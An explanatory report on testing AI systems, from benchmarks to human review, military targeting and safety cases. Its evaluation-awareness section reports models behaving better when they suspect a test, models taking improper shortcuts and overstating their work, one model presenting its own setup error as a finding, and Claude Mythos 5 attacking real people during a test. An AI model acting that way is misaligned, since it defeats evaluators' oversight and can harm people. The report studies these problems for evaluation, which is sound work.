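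The review also describes scores that mix several abilities. For example, a logic test that requires a strict answer format may fail a model that solves the puzzle but formats the answer wrongly. Such flaws do not make every benchmark useless, and the review examined test design, not how well scores predicted anything. Still, its findings are a reason to ask for evidence that a score predicts performance in the intended work before relying on it.

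The software used to test a model can affect its score as much as the questions do. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider's model. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded both scores, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Neither score is wrong, but a buyer would need to know which setup is closer to the software its own staff will use.

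Averages can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. An agency that wanted help with old computer code and chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for that work.

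Epoch then tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The researchers still counted every task as failed, because they would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it.

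Test scores fail to predict performance in use because a model can meet most of a task's requirements but rarely meet all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 65 percent, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 1.3 percent of the time, because 0.65^10 ≈ 0.013. At 95 percent per requirement, it will meet all ten about 60 percent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true rate would usually be higher, but it can't be calculated from an average score alone.

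Some of the errors would also escape a test that checks only final answers. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The mistake was in the experiment's setup, where few readers would look, and someone in a government office who trusted the report might have acted on it.

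A second round in November 2026 compared newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so using them as graders to save money is risky.

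The 17-point gap shows that two models can have nearly equal benchmark scores and differ substantially on a particular employer's work. It does not show that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. The benchmark deliberately excludes government work because its designers chose fields where they expect advanced models to have the most impact. The relief agency could not use either ranking to decide which model to use.

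An agency can run a more relevant test by drawing tasks from its own files, writing down in advance what acceptable work looks like, and having staff grade the results without knowing who or what produced them. This is slow, and graders may disagree. Tasks drawn from past files also cannot cover new uses that people find for the system after they have it. But without such a test, the agency would be choosing a chatbot for case files based on its scores in unrelated subjects such as mathematics.

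### When a model recognizes a test

An image classifier processes a photograph the same way whether or not it is part of a test. But a large language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary work, because it can detect signs of a test in the wording of a task or in an implausible detail. This evaluation awareness matters for military systems as well as chatbots. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven system to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 campaign against Iran.

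The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already warned that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

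The 96 percent is not a rate of misbehaviour or deception. A model may consider that it is in a test, decide that it probably isn't, and carry on. It may also be sure that it is in a test and behave exactly as it would anywhere else. How far the test misleads depends on four quantities:

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (a − c) × (u − s)

Here a is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and c is the same share in real use. The model fails at rate s when it suspects a test and at rate u when it does not. If s and u are equal, the test is accurate no matter how often the model suspects one. If, to use invented values, a is 96 percent, c is 5 percent, u is 5 percent and s is 1 percent, the failure rate would be about 1.2 percent in testing and 4.8 percent in real use. AISI's figure is at most an estimate of a, for one model in one set of tests.

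Even so, such a high value of a greatly weakens a clean result. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure but mentions the possibility of a test in 960 of them. If the model always behaves the same way, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 percent. If suspicion might change its behaviour, only the other 40 runs help estimate u, the failure rate when it does not suspect a test, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 percent. Even that limit may be too low, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the 40 runs without writing it down.

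There is much less evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment using a task that contained an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of AI behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

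The researcher had only a few days and called the work very tentative. The experiment used a single task and an explicit announcement, which may affect a model differently from its own suspicion. Some of the unannounced runs may also have aroused suspicion, in which case 34 percent understates the model's rate when it suspects nothing. In a wider set of such traps, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, a third of the rate of the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In other respects, such as overstating what it had done, Fable seemed about as dishonest as Opus. A buyer who saw only the trap results would have thought Fable far more honest than Opus.

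Uncertainty about whether models recognize tests also makes it hard to judge progress from one model to the next. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognizing them. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, expects such tests to become more misleading and interprets the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. That is possible, since greater awareness could hide worse behaviour, but the scores would also be similar if behaviour had not changed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models did better in tests because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

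Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

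Models from other developers gave similar results. In the formula, c is sometimes above zero and s can be higher than u, so a model in real use may do harm because it has mistaken the work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought the situation wasn't real.

### Realistic scenarios and checks inside the model

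The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because a model may notice inconsistencies. For a chatbot that drafts target briefings, testers could use complete files from past exercises, with the usual gaps and contradictions, instead of a short invented story with an obvious moral choice. Realistic scenarios take effort to build, and one that fooled one model may not fool the next. They can also be dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 was able to attack real people because its test was not sealed off from the outside world, but sealing off a test may itself help the model detect it.

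Testers can also try to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. A large difference is a clear warning that awareness matters, but a small one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have recognized the test both times.

A more direct approach is to examine what happens inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with tools that turn some of a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. An investigator reviews each test conversation with these tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the descriptions connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of conversations, and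 Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36 percent.

The 43 percent and AISI's 96 percent do not contradict each other, because they come from tests that measure different things. The internal check is more relevant to behaviour, because it tests for awareness that influenced a choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little on whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. A model that becomes more careful when it notices a test could get the same score as one that becomes more reckless.

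Internal checks also depend on how well the tools work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. These checks require access to the model's internal activity, which a buyer of a commercial service does not normally get. A government that relies on them must trust the developer's account or negotiate access for its own testers.

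## Human review as a safeguard, and how to test it

Tests before release leave some errors undiscovered, so officials often call an AI system ready on the ground that a person makes the final decision. But a reviewer protects people only by stopping errors, and testers can measure how many he or she stops:

errors that get through = proposals × share that are wrong × (1 − share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects)

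If 100 of the image aid's 1,000 daily proposals are wrong and a person makes every final decision, a reviewer who rejects 70 of the wrong ones lets 30 through, while a reviewer who approves everything lets all 100 through.

A reviewer needs enough time to examine each proposal, and information that did not come from the machine. Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong proposals are wrong because an old map marks a building as a barracks. A reviewer who checks them against the same map will approve all 40, even with unlimited time. The reviewer also needs the skill to recognize when the machine is wrong and the authority to refuse. An analyst who has to justify every refusal to a commander, but never an approval, has a strong reason to approve.

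### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. If that is right, telling reviewers to be careful will do little while their workload stays the same. Language models may make the problem worse, because their fluent explanations make their answers seem more credible.

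*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system. The key question was whether the figure was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7 percent of the 560. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The sample sizes were too small for more than a descriptive comparison.

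That 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Someone who relies on a reviewer to catch errors needs to know what happens when the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. In 12 of 5,264 observations, they lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction from the model. That is 0.2 percent of all observations, but 10 percent of the 120 in which the model was wrong. The share is probably higher among observations that the pathologists would have gotten right on their own, since they would have gotten some of the 120 wrong anyway.

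Pathologists in that trial improved with AI more often than they got worse, so the model was useful overall. A hospital with unfamiliar patients might get a worse result. If the model were wrong three times as often and the pathologists trusted it as much as before, they would adopt about three times as many of its errors.

Explaining a model's answers to reviewers does not reliably prevent its errors from misleading them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

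### How much time reviewers have

In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, Maven's roughly 1,000 targets came at an average of one every 86 seconds. American targeting doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry describe it, requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. If each of these three steps took ten minutes, the first day's targets would have needed 500 person-hours of review.

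The table extends this calculation to two higher rates that Kane and Chaudhry report. Project Maven says it has since reached 5,000 targets in one day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or 24,000 a day if sustained.

| Proposals in 24 hours | Average interval | Person-hours at 30 minutes each | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 500 | 63 |
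| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2,500 | 313 |
| 24,000 | 3.6 seconds | 12,000 | 1,500 |

Because several people can review proposals at once, each proposal can get more time than the interval between them. With 21 people on duty around the clock, a team could give 1,000 targets half an hour each in a day. Planners can also examine fixed sites, such as bases, long before a war. A high tempo therefore doesn't prove that review was inadequate, but an official can use it to work out how many qualified people to ask for. The official should plan for the busiest day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* counts more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so a staff just large enough for the average day would have had about a third of the hours needed on the first day.

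Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. This could improve review if analysts spend the saved time checking targets, or weaken it if commanders use the time to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them.

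Speed has clear benefits in other tasks, such as warning aircrews of threats. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to the Washington Institute. A commander could reasonably accept much less review for warnings than for strikes, because a false warning may send a crew on a detour, while a false target may lead to civilian deaths.

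The Washington Institute lists Israel's Lavender among the AI systems that the country has used for years to combine intelligence and recommend targets. According to a +972 Magazine investigation cited by Kane and Chaudhry, Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation reported that officers put the system's error rate at about 10 percent and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. On those figures, about 3,700 of the people flagged were not militants, and one reviewer could have gone through the whole list in about 206 hours. At half an hour per person, the review would have taken 18,500 hours.

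The Israeli military disputes parts of this account, and the 10 percent figure is an estimate by officers, which is weaker evidence than a documented test. Twenty seconds might be enough for a last look at a file that analysts had already built from other sources, but if Lavender's flag was the main evidence against a person, a review that short would leave almost no chance of finding a mistake.

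### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated and published a summary of its classified report.

The United States and its allies had deployed about 60 Patriot units to defend against ballistic missiles. In 30 days the units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. They also fired at a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, the battery had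 mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets.

The board described a complex chain of failures and often had too little data to establish exact causes. It found that the electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves performed very poorly, that Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and air defence systems, and that some batteries had only a weak link to their own battalion headquarters. An operator who doubted the display therefore had few other sources to check it against.

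The batteries also worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to assess each target. In Iraq, though, the nine enemy missiles arrived among some 41,000 allied flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

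Ordinary testing would probably have missed an error this rare. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and testers would have needed roughly 60,000 independent flights without an error to rule out such a rate with 95 percent confidence. But the faulty identification system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the people who decided that the system was ready had not acted on those results. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

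The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It added that this would require new software, displays and training, because an operator with the same display and habits as before is unlikely to make better decisions just by being given an approval button.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a death toll of more than 170. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. As of July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to the Associated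 Press (2026). O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November.

Without those findings, the public has only conflicting accounts of the cause. O'Connor summarizes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarizes an account in which former military officials blamed people rather than AI. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct error by the AI.

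The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but the note went unnoticed and the relevant systems did not exchange information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military, which might have had newer information.

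Some of these accounts are compatible. Maven could have processed an outdated record exactly as designed, and the staff could still have relied too much on the target list it produced. In that case, "human error" and "over-reliance on AI" may describe the same decision.

The right fix depends on which of these failures occurred. If the analyst's note never reached the people who approved the strike, they needed connected databases, and more time with the old record would not have helped. If they knew of the warnings and went ahead, either no one had the authority to stop the strike or someone had it and did not use it. If they trusted the system because it was usually right, the remedy might be training, or a rule that someone must look at a recent image before every strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible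 precautions, whichever part of the process failed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the company's Claude model had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Even if a person approved the target, Amodei's statement does not show what that person knew or how long they had to decide.

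### When people and AI do better together

Human review works well in some settings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software rated the risk of each examination and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk.

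Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for standard double reading. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. The trial's main purpose was to compare rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, either because the earlier examination missed them or because they developed later. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12 percent fewer than the 1.76 in the other group. The margin of error ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial did not establish an improvement, but it ruled out the 20 percent increase the researchers had set as their limit.

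The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, by 44 percent in the trial's interim results, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer. The good results may be partly due to the software directing a second expert to the examinations most likely to need one. A radiologist still read every examination, including those the software rated as low risk, and so could find a cancer the software had missed. Someone who sees only the image aid's list of proposals cannot find what the aid has missed.

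Trials of doctors using language models have had less consistent results. *AI Consilium* summarizes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial of decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model alone.

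A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives the first opinion. Physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. Again, physicians with AI did not clearly diagnose better than the AI alone.

The mammography and language-model trials differ in their tasks, users and technology, so they cannot establish why one pairing of human and AI did better than another. One plausible reason is that a radiologist answers a narrow question about a fully visible image, whereas a physician with a chatbot has to decide what to ask and judge an open-ended answer. The trials also made different comparisons. The Swedish trial found that adding AI improved on reading by two radiologists, but it had no group in which the software worked alone, so it could not measure how much the radiologists added. Anyone who relies on human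 review as a safeguard against AI errors also needs a comparison with the AI working alone.

Another design has the human and the machine assess each case independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This was better than conventional reading. The radiologists could not copy the AI's mistakes in their first reading, but the hospital had to pay for two full readings of every examination. The relief agency could adopt a cheaper version by having inspectors assess a random sample of homes before they see the aid's flags.

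### What a joint test should measure

A test of the image aid with its reviewers should compare how accurately the aid alone, analysts alone and analysts using the aid assess the same photographs. If analysts using the aid let through as many errors as the aid makes alone, their approval adds no protection. In the 2024 comparison, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven did, but that result does not show what they would have done if they had seen Maven's suggestions.

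Testers should record how often reviewers reject wrong proposals and, separately, how often they reject correct ones, because the total number of rejections can mislead. Suppose 100 of the aid's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 100 proposals. The log would show the same total whether the reviewer rejected exactly the wrong ones or picked at random, rejecting about 10 wrong proposals and 90 correct ones.

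The more accurate the system, the more proposals this test requires. If 2 percent of proposals are wrong, testers need about 2,500 proposals to observe 50 errors. If reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors, the margin of error on that rate is still about 11 percentage points, and larger if the errors resemble one another. Testers could save time by making half the proposals wrong, but reviewers who see an error every minute will probably be more suspicious than those who see one an hour, so the test would overestimate the share of errors they catch in ordinary work.

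The test should also last a full shift and run at the pace expected on the busiest day. Kane and Chaudhry call for experiments that measure how closely operators examine proposals at operational tempo. Testers can run the same cases at several speeds to find the rate at which reviewers start to miss many more errors, and those deciding on readiness can then set a limit below that rate. Testers should measure the size of the errors as well as their number, since in *Stuck on Suggestions* only the size changed under time pressure.

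Some of the test cases should contain errors that no one can see in the aid's output. For the army, one case might be a former barracks that is now a school, with the newer information in a separate database. These cases would show whether reviewers look for that information and can get to it in time. The same reviewers would score much better on a test in which every error is visible in the photograph.

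A test of reviewers' authority to refuse must involve the rest of the chain of command. In an exercise, an officer could press for quick approval of a doubtful target, and testers could count how many refusals the commander upholds. They could also track whether each warning reaches the person who approves the strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. In an exercise, testers can check the answer for every target, including those the reviewers approved without hesitation.

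## What counts as adequate assurance

Good tests of the image aid, its software and its reviewers would give an official error rates. The official still has to decide whether those rates are low enough and whether the results of separate tests together justify using the system. For that, the official needs a limit on acceptable risk, preferably set before the results come in, and an argument from the results about whether the system meets that limit.

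### Four ways to set the bar

The best-known standard is civil aviation's numerical failure target. Under the US rule on airliner systems (reproduced by CustomsMobile), a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. European guidance quoted by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually express this as fewer than one failure per billion flight hours.

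The figure comes from past accidents. When regulators set the target, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one catastrophic system failure per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and gave each an equal share:

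1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A number fixed in advance makes it hard for an official under pressure to lower the standard after a disappointing test. Engineers can also divide it among components. But nobody can confirm a rate this low by testing the finished product, so aviation engineers calculate it from parts whose failure rates they know. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If 1 percent of one channel's failures also disable the other, the rate rises to about once in ten million hours, a hundred times the target. Two image models trained on similar photographs probably share far more than 1 percent of their mistakes. The European guidance treats its probability figures as aids to engineering judgement, and the FAA's circular on the same subject, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a separate heading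 for justifying assumptions and data sources.

British safety law often uses a different standard, which requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, takes the definition from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are in "gross disproportion" to it. HSE explains that a safety measure is therefore still compulsory if it costs somewhat more than it saves.

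Suppose a second reviewer would cost the relief agency $300,000 a year and would stop 20 families from wrongly losing $10,000 each. The cost is 1.5 times the $200,000 benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the agency should probably hire the reviewer. This standard can be applied even when nobody can state a credible failure rate for the whole system, and it still requires cheap improvements when the system has a good test score.

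The gross disproportion test is weak because "gross" has no fixed meaning. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP requires, and the trade magazine SHP Online reports that in a later case Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the test an unjustified gloss on the law. The owner also weighs the cost against the risk, even when other people bear the risk. An army, for example, would decide whether to pay for extra review of its targets, and foreign civilians would be at risk if it didn't. And if a bad model has no affordable fix, its risk may already be as low as reasonably practicable. British regulators guard against that with upper limits on tolerable risk, such as a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

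A third option is to require that the system do no worse than the people or system it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach, with careful and competent human drivers as the standard. Human errors are usually common enough to count, so testers can make the comparison with far fewer cases than a one-in-a-billion target would need. This approach also takes into account the harm of waiting. If inspectors with clipboards miss more damaged homes than the aid does, delaying deployment leaves more families without help.

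An AI targeting aid can have a lower error rate than human analysts and still make more errors, because it proposes more targets. Analysts who propose 100 targets a day and get 12 percent wrong make 12 mistakes, while an aid that proposes 1,000 and gets 10 percent wrong makes 100. The errors may also fall on different people, for instance if the aid mostly misidentifies homes with metal roofs.

Quality can also decline if each new version is compared only with the one before it. Testers must allow a margin for chance, and the Swedish mammography trial would have allowed up to 20 percent more interval cancers. If an agency replaced its system five times and each version made 20 percent more errors than the last, the final version would make about 2.5 times as many errors as the original (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). The agency can prevent this by comparing every new version with the original human performance.

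Aviation regulators assess software by whether its developers complied with a prescribed process. Under the DO-178C standard, developers of the most critical programs must trace each requirement to code and tests, and show that their tests exercise every condition that affects a decision in the code. An inspector can check this work before release, without waiting for rare failures. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* likewise explains how following good practice helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Most of the US minimum practices for high-impact AI also prescribe a process.

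A careful process can still produce a bad system, and older processes may not suit learned models. The code that runs an image model mostly repeats a few arithmetic operations, so a handful of photographs would exercise nearly all of it. The developer could then report almost complete test coverage even if the model cannot recognize a flooded house.

Aviation combines a numerical target, a ban on catastrophe from a single failure, and process rules for software. An official could also combine standards for the image aid. A limit on the number of errors that get past reviewers each day would address the harm most directly. Below that limit, the official could still require every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A comparison with unaided analysts would show whether the aid is worth having. The official would require compliance with process rules before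 testing starts, but would not accept it in place of test results.

### What the American memorandum leaves unmeasured

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directs US national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines all four terms but sets no threshold for any of them.

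Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the requirements and conditions the agency sets. An aid required to find half the armoured vehicles on clear days is reliable if it does only that. The definition also doesn't specify how long the system must run without failure or how sure testers must be that it will.

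Robustness means maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. This definition includes no minimum level, so an aid whose recall drops from 95 percent to 60 percent in smoke could meet it, even though 60 percent may be too low for its users. Testers also have to choose which unintended conditions to try, because they can't try them all. In some of these conditions, the aid's safest response is to refuse to answer, which a simple performance score would count as a failure.

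Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. Tests of a language model's answers are indirect evidence of steerability, because a model can give the desired answers without having adopted the objectives. The definition also doesn't specify who does the steering, and a model that a commander can easily redirect may be just as easy for an intruder to redirect.

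Controllability covers monitoring a system's operation and outcomes and taking corrective action as needed, but this definition doesn't include a time limit. Suppose the share of wrong proposals from the image aid rises from 10 to 20 percent and the unit takes three days to notice. At 1,000 proposals a day, reviewers will have received 300 extra wrong ones by then. If they approve some of them, later corrections can't undo the resulting strikes.

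In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency, calls the standard precise. Its vocabulary is, but two agencies could apply it to the same aid and reach opposite decisions. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The memorandum gave senior defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standardized test methods for review. Those methods could supply the measures the standard lacks, although each agency would still need to set thresholds for its own uses.

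### How a safety case works

Once an official has a standard, someone has to show that the system meets it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The paper also cites 2014 evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation.

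Assurance begins with identifying hazards, which are possible sources of harm. For the relief agency, the main hazard is that the AI system and its reviewers miss a damaged home and the family gets no help. The agency then writes a top-level claim that someone could prove wrong: after a storm, at most 2 percent of families with damaged homes go without an inspection.

The claim should also specify its operating conditions. It might apply only to detached houses in three coastal counties, photographed by day under clear skies within three days of the storm, and assessed with a named version of the model and 12 trained reviewers.

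The agency then divides the top claim into sub-claims that it can support separately. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A claim may be false, the evidence may be unsound, or sound evidence may not support the claim. The table shows such a case with invented evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The aid and its reviewers flag at least 90 percent of damaged homes. | Inspectors visited randomly chosen homes after two storms and found 1,000 damaged ones. The aid and its reviewers had flagged 930. | The vendor had trained the model on photographs of the same storms. |
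| At least 80 percent of the families they miss phone the agency and get an inspection. | Of the 70 families they missed, 60 had phoned and received one. | Phones worked after both storms, and may not after the next. |
| Staff notice when the operating conditions do not hold and switch to ordinary inspections. | In two drills, staff noticed cloudy photographs and a new model version. | Staff knew that the drills would contain a problem. |

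If the first two sub-claims are true, the top claim follows by arithmetic, as long as the conditions hold:

share of families left out ≤ 10% missed × 20% who do not get through = 2%

In the evidence, only 10 of 1,000 families (1 percent) went without an inspection, so the case looks strong. If the homes are treated as independent, the 930 in 1,000 figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, which keeps it above 90 percent. The agency can address the first defeater by asking the vendor for its list of training images, or by repeating the test after a storm more recent than the model.

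The telephone is the weakest part of the process. Sixty out of 70 families is 86 percent, but with so small a sample the margin of error is about eight points, so the true share could be below 80 percent even when phones work. A severe hurricane may also bring down the network in the places with the most damage. If only half of the missed families get through, 3.5 percent of all families with damaged homes go without an inspection. Testing only the model would not reveal this problem, because the model would perform exactly as well as before.

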